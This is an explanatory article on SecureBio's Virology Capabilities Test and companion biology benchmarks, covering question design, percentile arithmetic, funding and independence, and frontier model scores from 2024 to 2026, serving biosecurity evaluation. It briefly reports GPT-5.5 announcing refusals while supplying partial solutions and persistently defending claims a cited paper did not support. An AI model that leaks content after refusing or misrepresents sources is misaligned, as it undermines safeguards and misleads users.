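# How AI models rank against expert virologists on independently run tests, and what the rankings say about biological risk

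## What do the virology tests ask, and who runs them?

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratory work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, built it to compare AI models with human virologists, and published the first results in April 2025. The top model, OpenAI's o3, outscored 94% of the virologists, even though each of them faced only questions from their own declared specialities. o3 answered 43.8% of the whole set correctly, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. The virologists averaged 22.1% on the questions matched to them, and had internet access, as Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

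Chow first reported the finding in TIME magazine, in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, where experts called it a double-edged sword. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), SecureBio's executive director and its then director of AI, write in their review of the year, *SecureBio AI*, that a US House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing on AI and biology kept returning to the test. They add that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in the safety documents for major releases.

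The VCT is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used mainly to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A benchmark score measures what a model can answer, but not its uplift, which is how much more people achieve with the model than without it. Mueller and Donoughe call the step from benchmark performance to real-world risk an open question.

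### Why virology, and why failed experiments

Virology is dual-use. Someone who can reliably grow a virus, alter its genes and interpret the results has skills that vaccine research needs and that a person planning a deliberate release would also want. Until recently, few people had them. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), an AI Frontiers article linked to the Center for AI Safety, which published the VCT jointly with SecureBio, attributes this scarcity partly to long training and a literature that outsiders can hardly decipher, and partly to the certified facilities, security clearances and medical surveillance required for work on dangerous pathogens. The article warns that AI models will turn amateurs into capable threats. A chatbot can shorten the learning but can't provide a clearance or a laboratory, and much of the later argument about these tests is over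 how much of the difficulty lies in learning the skills and how much in meeting those other requirements.

Many earlier biology benchmarks tested textbook facts with exam-style questions. SecureBio objected that such questions miss troubleshooting, which takes up a good deal of laboratory work. When cells die or an image is ambiguous, researchers have to judge what went wrong and what to try next. People who are good at this rely on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that they learned by doing and that is seldom written down. Researchers share it in lab meetings and corridor conversations.

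Ho and Berg, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, judged the VCT substantially more informative about real-world biological risk than the two other benchmarks that developers used most often in mid-2025. They thought one of these, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), was close to a science quiz. The other, LAB-Bench, includes a section that asks models to find artificial errors inserted into published protocols. Ho and Berg doubted that these errors resemble real ones, and noted that a wrongdoer could look up the correct protocol. Questions that virologists draw from failed experiments avoid both objections.

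A written question can test only the tacit knowledge that an expert manages to put into words. No multiple-choice test can measure manual skill, which Ho and Berg call "somatic" tacit knowledge. People at SecureBio tend to think that scientists overestimate how much knowledge can't be written down. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, Donoughe reports that researchers overestimate both how hard it is to put their knowledge into legible form and how much they agree with one another. He presents this as a finding so far, and says that how much expertise is irreducibly tacit is an empirical question his former group is still working on.

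The virologists who took part gave some evidence that the questions matter in laboratory work. Afterwards, SecureBio asked some of them whether a language model that matched their performance on such problems would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, though none of them was using a language model in the laboratory at the time.

### How 500 questions became 322

SecureBio began by recruiting virologists, some by e-mail and many in person at the 43rd annual meeting of the American Society for Virology. Recruits needed at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and they averaged just under six. When a headline says that a model beat the experts on this test, those experts can therefore include doctoral students as well as established researchers.

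Sixty-eight contributors wrote more than 500 questions based on problems from their own work. Other experts then checked and edited every question in a double-blind review, in which neither the writers nor the reviewers knew who the others were. Finally, SecureBio removed the questions that non-experts could answer with a web search. This left 322 questions, so more than a third of the originals were cut. AI Frontiers gives the number of virologists as 57 and places o3 at the 95th percentile, where SecureBio has 94%, but these differences are too small to affect the finding.

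The web-search filter removes questions that a diligent outsider would answer well, which lowers everyone's accuracy and makes the test hard by design. The review settles which answers count as correct, so each answer key records the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio interprets the low human average as a sign that individual specialists were worse than it had expected at finding the consensus of their own field, while models that had learned from the whole field's writing were surprisingly good at it. Strictly speaking, a high VCT score means close agreement with a small panel. For standard methods, the panel's answer will usually be right, but an unusual remedy that works would get no credit, whether a model or a virologist proposed it.

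Of the 322 questions, 221 include an image, such as a microscope photograph, and 101 are text only. According to SecureBio's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the subjects include isolating viruses, manipulating their genes, growing cells in culture and finding out why an experiment failed. Cai (2025), a member of SecureBio's AI team, explains in the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that the model gets a scenario with the necessary information and has to say which factors to change and which are irrelevant. Cai notes that the test covers only a single exchange, whereas a researcher with a real problem would go back and forth.

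This invented question about an undergraduate lab exercise illustrates the format of the tests. A student sorts DNA fragments by size, using an electric current to pull them through a slab of jelly called a gel. All lanes hold the same sample, but in the photograph the bands in the middle lanes have moved further than those at the edges, so each row curves like a smile. Which of these changes would help to straighten the rows: (a) lowering the voltage, (b) using colder buffer, the salt solution around the gel, (c) loading twice as much DNA, or (d) staining the gel for longer?

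The bands curve because the middle of the gel runs hotter than the edges, so (a) and (b) are correct. More DNA would only thicken the bands, and longer staining would only make them easier to see. In the multiple-response format, a model must select every correct statement and no incorrect one. Choosing only (a) scores zero, as does choosing (a), (b) and (c). Four statements allow fifteen different selections, so a blind guess would succeed about one time in fifteen, compared with one in four on an ordinary multiple-choice question. The VCT also has an open-ended form, in which the model must produce the remedy without a list of options. SecureBio would have filtered out this gel question because anyone with a search engine could solve it in a couple of minutes.

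SecureBio excluded general methods of molecular and cellular biology from the VCT, along with a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. Laboratories use the remaining techniques every day for beneficial research, and SecureBio chose them because they have dual-use potential or lie close to methods that do. SecureBio says that the test "does not measure hazardousness per se". Inferring danger from a high VCT score requires assuming that a model that can rescue an ordinary virus culture could also help with one that nobody should be growing. The assumption is reasonable, since many of the techniques are the same, but the VCT does not test it. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, discusses such tests in the outline of an international working group to which SecureBio gives technical input. It says that, depending on their design, the tests can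 inform conclusions about a model's capability, its safeguards or human uplift, but that none of them measures biological risk directly.

Three companion tests, which SecureBio does not publish, cover some of the neighbouring ground.

- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test follows the VCT's design in text-only form and covers practical work on a few pathogens that a panel of experts singled out as especially worrying for misuse.
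- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, also text-only, covers the everyday methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs, and so takes in much of what the VCT leaves out.
- World Class Bio asks for free-form answers on advanced biology that only a handful of specialists know.

### Who pays, and in what sense the tests are independent

SecureBio has one division, Detection, that looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs, and another that tests AI models. In a note accompanying Donoughe's post, executive director Ben Mueller recalls that the AI division grew out of demand from AI firms, which wanted help understanding what their own models could do in biology. The Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC were also partners in the VCT study, Chow reported.

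The AI industry and philanthropy both contributed funding. According to *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, supported the VCT's development through its work with the AI Safety Fund. Open Philanthropy (2024), now Coefficient Giving, recommended $4 million over three years for SecureBio's general support. Its *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a further $37,000 to measure how virologists score on the VCT as a group, which is a fairer comparison for a model trained on many virologists' papers.

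SecureBio also sells its work to AI developers and governments. According to Mueller and Donoughe, several developers have licensed its tests, and it assesses models before their release. SecureBio has a contract with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and SecureBio (2026) announced that it is part of a consortium that will supply evaluations, including the VCT, to the European Commission's AI Office over three years.

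SecureBio says in its published rules that it alone decides the methods of an assessment, controls the analysis and wording of its public reports, and never accepts funding that depends on the results. Some developers pay the costs of their assessments, and SecureBio discloses which ones in its reports. Developers see a report before publication and may point out confidential business information for removal, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. To guard against a model having seen the questions in training, SecureBio keeps some of its evaluation tasks private and compares scores on those with scores on the rest.

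There is some evidence that the rules hold in practice, because two reports include findings that a developer would not have asked for. The report on GPT-5.5 recorded that the model sometimes announced a refusal and then supplied part of the solution. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* stated that OpenAI's next flagship refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best performers refuse over 90%.

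Doubts about SecureBio's independence rest more on its reliance on developers than on any known interference. Developers decide whether an outside group can test an unreleased model, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to stay on good terms with them. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's full capability, but SecureBio kept the final say over method. SecureBio also supplies developers with lists of dangerous topics and with datasets for filtering hazardous biology out of training material. Mueller and Donoughe say that developers have used them for several frontier models, so SecureBio may be testing models that it helped to shape.

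This question became more pressing when the OpenAI Foundation, a philanthropic body that holds a stake in the company OpenAI, gave SecureBio's Detection division $17.2 million to speed up its early-warning system. SecureBio says that the money may fund only Detection, that the AI team has its own leadership and budget, and that the grant places no limits on what anyone may publish. Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* that it charges developers a market rate for evaluations but refuses separate grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates. Whether SecureBio's grant would breach such a rule depends on whether the foundation and the company count as one organisation.

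Any bias could run in either direction. Ho and Berg argue that developers have a motive to understate biological capability, because a high reading brings extra safety work, and that third parties may therefore deserve more trust. A biosecurity organisation has the opposite motive, since alarming scores make its work look more necessary. The percentile rankings are probably the part of SecureBio's output least open to either pressure. They come from a fixed set of questions with settled answers, and SecureBio says it runs models from nine companies through the same pipeline with identical configurations. The Frontier Model Forum says that safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can obtain the VCT dataset and run it themselves, so outsiders can check the results. Judgements about how dangerous a model is, or how well its safeguards work, depend much more on the evaluator's discretion.

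## How is a model's percentile against virologists worked out?

SecureBio compares a model with each virologist separately, using only the questions chosen for that person. The model's expert percentile is the share of tested virologists it outscores. One model can have a higher percentile than another but lower accuracy, which is the share of questions answered correctly.

### One virologist at a time

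SecureBio gave each virologist a set of questions, the matched subset, tailored to their declared specialities. According to AI Frontiers, nobody received a question they had helped write or review.

Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by SecureBio and the data company Scale AI. At that pace, one person would need about 80 to 160 hours to answer all 322 questions, which is a practical reason for giving each expert a subset.

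The models choose from the same lists of statements under the same all-or-nothing marking. SecureBio takes the model's accuracy on the questions in a virologist's subset and sets it beside that virologist's own accuracy. If the model's figure is higher, the virologist counts as outscored. As a formula:

expert percentile = 100 × (number of virologists for whom m > h) ÷ n

The virologists' scores together form the human baseline. Each virologist's accuracy on their matched subset of questions is compared with the model's accuracy on the same questions. o3's place at the 94th percentile means that it was more accurate than 94% of the virologists in these comparisons.

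Unlike students ranked by percentile on a school exam, the virologists each answered a different subset of questions, and some subsets are probably harder than others. A virologist who scored 30% on a hard subset may know more than one who scored 40% on an easy subset, so the baseline can't rank the virologists against one another. It only shows whether a model did better than each of them on that person's questions.

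SecureBio's posts describe the percentile as the share of experts whom a model outperforms, but give no rule for ties. Taken literally, that description counts a tie against the model, as the formula does. If the model and the virologist each took the test once, ties could be common, because a person who answers ten questions can only get one of eleven scores. But SecureBio ran each model at least ten times for the accuracy scores in its report on GPT-5.5. If it also averages those runs before comparing the model with a virologist, the model's score will usually fall between two scores the virologist could get, so ties will be rare. Averaging also evens out the model's lucky and unlucky answers, whereas the virologist has only one attempt.

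### Why a more accurate model can rank lower

Suppose that five virologists and two models take a test of this kind. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Virologist's own score | Model A on the same questions | Model B on the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologist 1 | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| Virologist 2 | 20% | 25% | 60% |
| Virologist 3 | 20% | 25% | 60% |
| Virologist 4 | 30% | 35% | 60% |
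| Virologist 5 | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| Mean | 26% | 28% | 46% |
| Virologists outscored | | 4 of 5 (80%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

Model B is far more accurate, yet it ranks 20 percentile points lower because the formula counts a narrow win the same as a large one. Model A beats four virologists by only 5 points each. Model B beats three by 30 or 40 points and loses to the other two by 5 points each. Someone who wanted advice would get better answers from model B in most of these specialities, but poor ones in the first.

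On the real test, a model's accuracy and percentile can also differ because they weight the questions differently. Reflection AI, a developer of open-weight models, ran several of SecureBio's tests, and its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for accuracy that weights every question equally. In the percentile, a question that matches four virologists' specialities counts in four comparisons, and one outside everyone's specialities isn't counted. A model that is strong in the specialities common among the virologists therefore ranks higher than its accuracy would suggest.

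SecureBio's launch post in April 2025 gave accuracy and percentile for three models, which ranked in the same order on both. o3 had 43.8% accuracy and was at the 94th percentile, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had 37.6% and was at the 81st, and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 33.6% and was at the 75th. The gaps in percentile were not proportional to the gaps in accuracy. Gemini led Claude by 4 percentage points in accuracy and 6 percentile points, while o3 led Gemini by 6.2 percentage points and 13 percentile points.

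AI Frontiers also lists percentiles of 89 for OpenAI's o1, 67 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 53 for GPT-4o, but doesn't give their accuracies. So o1 ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro, but as the invented example shows, that doesn't mean it answered more questions correctly.

The launch post also contains the most quoted comparison, o3's 43.8% against the virologists' average of 22.1%. This is rougher than the percentile because o3 was scored on the whole test, while the virologists were scored only on the subsets matched to them. The gap would look too wide if those subsets were harder than the rest of the test, and too narrow if they were easier. The percentile avoids this problem by comparing the model and the virologists on the same questions.

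Developers who run the test themselves may be limited to the rougher comparison between the model's score and the experts' score. Reflection AI reports that its Beam model answered 52% of the text-only questions correctly in a revised version of the VCT, released in July 2026, against 21.1% for experts. To turn that 30.9-point gap into a percentile, a developer would need each virologist's score and the list of questions that person answered.

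"Better than the average expert" is also ambiguous, because the average may be the mean or the median. The five invented virologists have a mean of 26% and a median of 20%. A model that scored 22% on every subset would outscore three of them and beat the median but not the mean. At the launch, the Center for AI Safety announced that all but one of the frontier models outperformed the human experts, but didn't say which average it meant. Cai said more specifically that GPT-4o matched the median virologist within that person's narrow area, which fits the 53% figure in AI Frontiers.

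### How precise the percentiles are

A percentile's precision depends mainly on how many virologists took the test. SecureBio doesn't give that number in its posts, but a hypothetical panel of 40 can illustrate the size of the uncertainty.

Suppose these 40 are a random sample of virologists with similar training, and a model outscores 38 of them, or 95%. The 95% confidence interval for the share it would outscore among all such virologists runs from about 83% to 99%. A second model that outscored 35 of the 40 would be listed at the 88th percentile, and the seven-point gap between the two models would come from only three virologists' scores.

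If a model outscores all 40 virologists on a panel, the result supports only the claim that it outscores at least about 93% of such virologists, at one-sided 95% confidence. If p is the true share of virologists the model outscores, its chance of beating 40 chosen at random is p⁴⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.928. A model that outscores 95% of virologists would still have about a 13% chance of beating all 40, so doing so doesn't prove that a model would outscore every virologist.

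The panel's real size can be estimated from the published percentages, because each must come from a whole number of people. A panel of 40 could not have produced 94, 81 and 75%, but a panel of 36 could, if the models outscored 34, 29 and 27 people. It would also produce the 89, 67 and 53% in AI Frontiers, from 32, 24 and 19 people. Thirty-six is the smallest panel that fits all six figures, but 64 and 72 also fit, so this is only an educated guess. If the panel had 36 people, the interval for o3 at the launch was about 82 to 98%, and outscoring all 36 would support a claim of "at least about 92%".

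The virologists were volunteers, but all these calculations treat them as a random sample. People who agree to spend hours on a difficult test may be keener, or have more free time, than their colleagues, and no formula can correct for that difference.

Each virologist's score is also uncertain, because the subsets are small. In an extreme case, the GPT-5.5 report has a chart for World Class Bio, one of SecureBio's companion tests, that shows the model ahead of every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. The report still places GPT-5.5 at the 100th percentile on that test, so SecureBio presumably excluded this expert. That seems sensible, but it means someone has to decide how many questions an expert must answer to be counted.

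A virologist who would get 22% of VCT questions right in the long run has a 39% chance of getting at least one of two questions right, and so of scoring 50% or more. On ten questions, the chance of reaching 50% is about 5%. Because of luck, a few virologists will therefore outscore a model that knows more than they do, and a few will score below a model that knows less. This lowers the ranking of strong models and raises that of weak ones, so asking each person more questions would probably spread the models further apart.

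SecureBio's report gives no margin of error for the percentile. It does give one for accuracy scores, such as GPT-5.5's 52.0% on the VCT, plus or minus 0.3 points. A margin this small can only describe how much the score varied from run to run. If the 322 questions are a sample of all the practical problems that SecureBio might have asked about, the choice of questions alone adds a standard error of nearly 3 points.

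### What an expert average of 22.1% means

The experts' average score of 22.1% seems low, possibly because they weren't very expert. They averaged just under six years in research, about what someone has at the end of a doctorate or soon after. A panel of laboratory heads might have done better, though some of them will not have done lab work themselves for years.

The experts did know a good deal that outsiders don't. Zhang and colleagues gave VCT questions to people with degrees in subjects such as English, sociology and film, who could search the internet but not use a language model. These novices scored 5.1%, with up to 90 minutes for each question. The study reports a score of 22.2% for the experts, nearly the same as SecureBio's figure. The experts therefore scored more than four times as high as the novices, in a third of the time or less.

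Strict marking explains much of the rest. Suppose a question has five statements, and a virologist judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all five right is 0.74⁵, or 22%. So someone who is right about three statements in four would score close to the experts' average of 22.1%. This is only an illustration, because real questions have between four and ten statements and judgements about them are hardly independent. But it shows that the experts' average doesn't mean virologists give bad advice four times out of five.

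Time and motivation may also have held the experts back. Half an hour is enough to read a scenario and look up a few papers, but in the laboratory a virologist can spend days on a problem and repeat the experiment with better controls. Virologists also have a stronger reason to persist with their own experiments than with a stranger's questions. Neither limitation applies to models. But the virologists could search the internet, while Reflection AI gave the models no tools on this test. It is not known how high the experts would have scored with a week per question and a prize for the best result.

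The ban on consulting colleagues may matter more than the time limit, because virologists normally troubleshoot failed experiments by asking one another. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's launch post recalls that when experiments failed during his doctorate, he and his fellow researchers asked several people who each had years of practice in some variation of the technique. They showed these people images and lab notebook pages and described what they planned to try next.

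SecureBio bases its own explanation on this habit. The answer keys record a group's consensus, and a language model has learned from papers, patents and online forums where hundreds of specialists shared parts of their experience. SecureBio calls the result "the wisdom of the crowd", with the model as the intermediary. On this account, o3 outscored individual virologists because it drew on something like the combined knowledge of many specialists.

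Simple arithmetic makes the explanation plausible. If three of the same imaginary virologists, who are each right about a statement 74% of the time, vote on each one, the majority will be right 83% of the time. The chance of getting all five statements right then rises from 22% to 40%, and with five voters it reaches 54%. A small committee could therefore match o3's 43.8%. These figures assume that the voters make their mistakes independently. A real committee would gain less, because virologists who learned from the same manuals will share some of their errors.

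The study of virologists working as a group, which Open Philanthropy funded, could help answer this question. If groups score near 50%, the consensus explanation is probably right, and the models of 2025 were roughly as skilled as a few virologists working together. If groups stay near 25%, either the models contain knowledge that virologists cannot easily pool, or the answer keys are flawed.

Some answers in the experts' key may be wrong. SecureBio says it noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key, and that it began to think about how to measure progress where expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard. Donoughe describes benchmarks of this type as "quantized chunks of human expert knowledge", so they also include any mistakes the experts made.

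The models' own scores suggest that most of the answer keys are sound. If the keys were arbitrary, a model that had never seen them could not match 40 or 50% of them exactly, unless the wording of the statements gave the answers away. If a key is wrong, a model and a virologist who both answer correctly lose the same mark, which has little effect on the ranking. If a key records the usual practice but other practices also work, the percentile favours whoever answers more conventionally. That will often be the model, since it was trained on the whole field's writing, while a virologist may have spent six years in a laboratory with its own methods.

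The percentile compares a model with virologists working alone under a time limit, on questions that reward the common view. This understates what virologists in a university department can do, because they can ask colleagues for help. For misuse, the lone virologist may be the better comparison. Someone trying to grow a dangerous virus in secret could not show colleagues pictures of failed cultures. SecureBio also says that the VCT covers exactly the problems on which virologists expect people to fail without experienced guidance.

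## How have models ranked since 2024?

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to outscore the median virologist on the VCT. OpenAI's o3 reached the 94th percentile in April 2025, and by spring 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had outscored every virologist who took the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have since done the same, and they have the highest accuracies in SecureBio's reports.

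The table shows SecureBio's own runs. The first two rows come from SecureBio's launch post, the next two from its report on GPT-5.5, and the last from its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Developer | Date | Accuracy | Expert percentile | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | Released February 2024 | Not in the launch post | Above the median | Tested after release |
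| o3 | OpenAI | Results published April 2025 | 43.8% | 94th | Full test, with images |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | By spring 2026 | Below 52.0% | 100th (first model to reach it) | Full test, with images |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Tested 2–9 April 2026 | 52.0% ± 0.3 | 100th | Full test, with images; pre-release version; OpenAI's biology filters off; at least ten runs; no refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Limited release 26 June 2026 | About 54% | 100th | Pre-release version; OpenAI's biology filters off; without OpenAI's Codex software |

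The limit for Gemini 3.1 Pro is inferred. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than any other leading model SecureBio had tested, so Gemini must have scored lower.

### The early results

SecureBio tested Gemini 1.5 Pro some time after its release and was surprised to find that models had begun to outscore virologists about a year before anyone measured it. That delay has since disappeared; SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released them.

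SecureBio points out that models overtook the median virologist before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, arrived in autumn 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which was a reasoning model, probably did so because of what they had learned in training. This fits SecureBio's view that the models had absorbed the field's consensus. Reasoning may have helped later models overtake more of the panel. OpenAI's o1 and o3, both reasoning models, ranked higher, but they were also newer and had other improvements.

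The launch results included at least one open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. eWeek reported scores of 38.6% for that model, DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and 37.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. R1 can't read images, so its score almost certainly covers only the 101 text-only questions (39 correct out of 101 is 38.6%), while Gemini's covers the whole test. eWeek also seems to have listed o1's score under GPT-4, so it is a weak source for any single score.

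In *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models on eight biology tests, ten times each. The top score on the text-only VCT rose more than fourfold over the period he studied. The multiple is that large partly because the starting score was low. For example, a fourfold rise to 44% would start from 11%. Ten runs per test make it unlikely that luck explains the rise. But Justen also co-authored the VCT, so his study isn't an independent check on the quality of its questions and answer keys.

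### From the 94th percentile to the 100th

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the GPT-5.6 models, cites the original VCT paper for a human panel of 36 virologists. The launch percentages had suggested the same number, which means o3 outscored 34 of them. If SecureBio still uses that panel, the rise from the 94th to the 100th percentile came from outscoring two more virologists.

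The panel's scores varied widely around an average of 22.1%. OpenAI notes that a virologist at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, so about eight of the 36 did at least that well. The top few virologists were therefore much harder to beat than the average scorer, either because they knew more or got lucky on a small set of questions.

GPT-5.5 was only the second frontier model in SecureBio's tests to outscore the whole panel, after one from Google, and the first from OpenAI. So as of April 2026, OpenAI's earlier models and every Anthropic model that SecureBio had ranked on the VCT still trailed at least one virologist. Google's earlier success is weak evidence that its model was far ahead, because SecureBio doesn't say how narrowly the others fell short.

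SecureBio received two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 and gave the knowledge tests to the newer one, with its thinking time set very high. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hazardous biology requests before they reach the model. The 52.0% therefore measures what the model could do on these questions, and an ordinary user might have got fewer correct answers.

GPT-5.6 Sol then set a new record. OpenAI gives SecureBio's best result for it as 53.5%, which SecureBio rounds to about 54%. SecureBio got this result without Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding work. A harness is the software around a model during a test, which supplies its instructions, tools and working loop. (OpenAI also reports 55.5% from a run of its own, but on a set of 350 questions, so that score doesn't belong in the table.)

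Sol scored 1.5 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5, a difference of about five questions out of 322. That is more than the 0.3-point margin SecureBio gives for GPT-5.5, but a different choice of questions could easily have erased it. Suppose the two models' results differed on 35 questions, with Sol right on 20 and GPT-5.5 right on 15. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that favourable to Sol about one time in four.

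Small differences in score are also unreliable because results for the same model name can vary between assessments. In its April report, SecureBio scored the pre-release GPT-5.5 at 53.2% on World Class Bio, the test of rare specialist knowledge. In OpenAI's account of SecureBio's later assessment, GPT-5.5 scored 59.7% on the same test. The model, the harness or the marking may have changed, but the difference of more than six points is four times Sol's lead on the VCT.

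### Human pathogens and molecular biology

GPT-5.5 scored at the 100th percentile on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, meaning it outscored every expert. It was the first OpenAI model to do so on the VCT, though earlier ones had already done so on the other three tests.

GPT-5.5 answered 64.7% (±0.2 points) of the questions correctly on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical work with certain influenza viruses, coronaviruses and poxviruses. It scored 56.2% (±0.5 points) on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers everyday techniques such as getting bacteria to take up DNA, cutting DNA with enzymes, and western blotting (detecting a particular protein in a sample).

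Images are probably one reason the VCT was the last of these tests on which a model outscored every expert. About two-thirds of its questions include an image, while the companion tests are all text. A model that reasons well about a written description may still misread a photograph of dying cells. SecureBio also scores models on the text-only part of the VCT. If earlier OpenAI models outscored every virologist on those questions but not on the full test, that would be strong evidence for this explanation.

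The difference could also come from the panels, because each test has its own experts and it is easier to outscore everyone in a small group. A model at the "100th percentile" on two tests may therefore have a more secure lead over human experts on one than on the other.

GPT-5.5 scored nearly 13 points higher on the human pathogen test than on the VCT. The questions on the human pathogen test may be easier for a model, partly because none of them has a picture. Readers would need the experts' average on each test to tell whether the model is unusually strong on the pathogens covered, which would be alarming because they are the ones SecureBio's advisers worry about most.

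Two older models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4, scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the human pathogen questions they answered, but GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the test and Opus 4 refused over 90%. Opus 4 also scored higher on molecular biology after refusing more than half the questions. Its score on less than a tenth of the human pathogen test is a poor guide to how it would do on the rest, because the questions a model refuses are unlikely to be a random selection.

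OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's best scores in SecureBio's testing were 68.4% on the human pathogen test and 60.0% on the molecular biology test. Both scores are almost four points higher than GPT-5.5's, and each gain is more than double the gain on the VCT. Sol outscored every human expert on all four tests, and every earlier model on all but the human pathogen test.

### What SecureBio's scientists found in conversation

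A test with fixed answers can't show how a model handles an open-ended discussion, so SecureBio had three of its scientists question the pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for about 22 hours. All three had doctorates, and together they had 36 years of laboratory experience in virology and microbiology.

In one exchange, a scientist described a set of samples and a research aim, and asked the model to propose experiments. Its proposals largely matched a study that researchers had carried out but not yet published, so it can't have been repeating a paper it had read. It then interpreted two figures from that study correctly, and more completely than GPT-5.4 did with the same information. The exchange is better evidence of scientific reasoning than any multiple-response score, but it is a single case that SecureBio selected.

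In one conversation, the model also misread a paper it cited, and kept defending claims the paper didn't support until the scientist pointed out the mistake. An expert can spot such a mistake, but a beginner probably couldn't. The VCT can't detect this persistence because it tests only single exchanges. In other conversations, the model declined to guess or described its protocol as only a reasonable starting point. SecureBio had not seen this caution from earlier models such as o3.

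Two of the scientists had trouble assessing the model's knowledge of their own areas of virology because it so often refused to answer. SecureBio avoided this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol by testing a "helpful-only" version, which has no trained refusals. SecureBio reported that this version gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks but still needed human input because its judgement was limited. That conclusion, like the one on GPT-5.5, depends on the impressions of SecureBio's own staff, who knew which model they were questioning.

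### The public dashboard

SecureBio doesn't write a full report on every model it tests, but on 17 June 2026 it announced a public dashboard for its scores. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Biological Capabilities Dashboard* (2025) records a grant of $18,550 for the project in March 2025, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. The grant was meant to provide better data for public debate about AI and biology.

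Cai showed the dashboard in a talk while SecureBio was still developing it. It charted the scores of leading models on biology tests, including some built by other groups. Scores were rising on every test, and Cai described many of the tests as "pretty much saturated", meaning that they could hardly separate the strongest models any more.

SecureBio says the finished dashboard covers nine companies, more than three years and over a dozen measures, so it must start before Gemini 1.5 Pro. It includes individual tests, a combined index of biological capability, and measures of how well safeguards work. SecureBio adds new models and tests as they appear.

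The scores all come from SecureBio's standardised pipeline. Developers' own results often differ in the number of attempts, the tools allowed or the version of the test, and using a common set-up rules out these differences as explanations for a gap between two companies' models. However, it can underrate models that do better with software designed for them. SecureBio gives results for GPT-5.6 Sol both with and without Codex, and the result without Codex is probably the fairer one to compare with other companies' models.

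### Pace, order and missing models

Accuracy on the VCT rose fastest before the test was public. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%, and six months later o3 scored 10.2 points higher. GPT-5.5 scored 8.2 points above o3 a year after that. Sol gained another 1.5 points within three months, a yearly rate close to that between o3 and GPT-5.5.

With so few scores, it is hard to say why progress slowed. The questions models still get wrong may be the hardest, may depend on images that models read badly, or may have faulty answer keys. The percentile is even less useful for judging the pace of progress, since it could rise only six more points after o3 and now can't rise any further.

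The order among developers has changed. Google's models were the first to pass the median and the first to pass the whole panel, while OpenAI had the highest accuracy at the launch and has it again in SecureBio's latest reports. The public record also favours OpenAI because it gave SecureBio early access to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which led to detailed public reports on both. Mueller and Donoughe write that SecureBio carried out several major evaluation projects with leading developers in 2025. SecureBio publishes its own reports only where it considers disclosure appropriate, so it may well have tested models it has published nothing about.

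The most obvious gap is the lack of scores for recent Anthropic models. The last one with a VCT score in these posts is the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. Opus 4 did well on the companion tests when it didn't refuse to answer, so the missing scores don't mean that Anthropic has fallen behind.

SecureBio says the most recent model it assessed before release was GPT-5.6 Sol. No SecureBio results were found for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its successors, or for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 series and Claude Opus 5.5. SecureBio's posts don't mention Google's Gemini 4. The dashboard may include some of these models, but until their scores are known, it is unclear whether Sol still leads.

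The missing scores for open-weight models matter more for misuse. A developer can add filters to a model that runs on its own servers, or withdraw it, but can't recall a model that people have downloaded, and those people can retrain it to stop refusing. SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 with leading open-weight models, and none matched its 52.0% on the VCT. The size of the gap is harder to establish, because DeepSeek-R1's score dates from early 2025 and Reflection AI's 52% for Beam is the developer's own result on a revised, text-only version of the test. Neither score shows how long open-weight models take to match a model that outscored every virologist.

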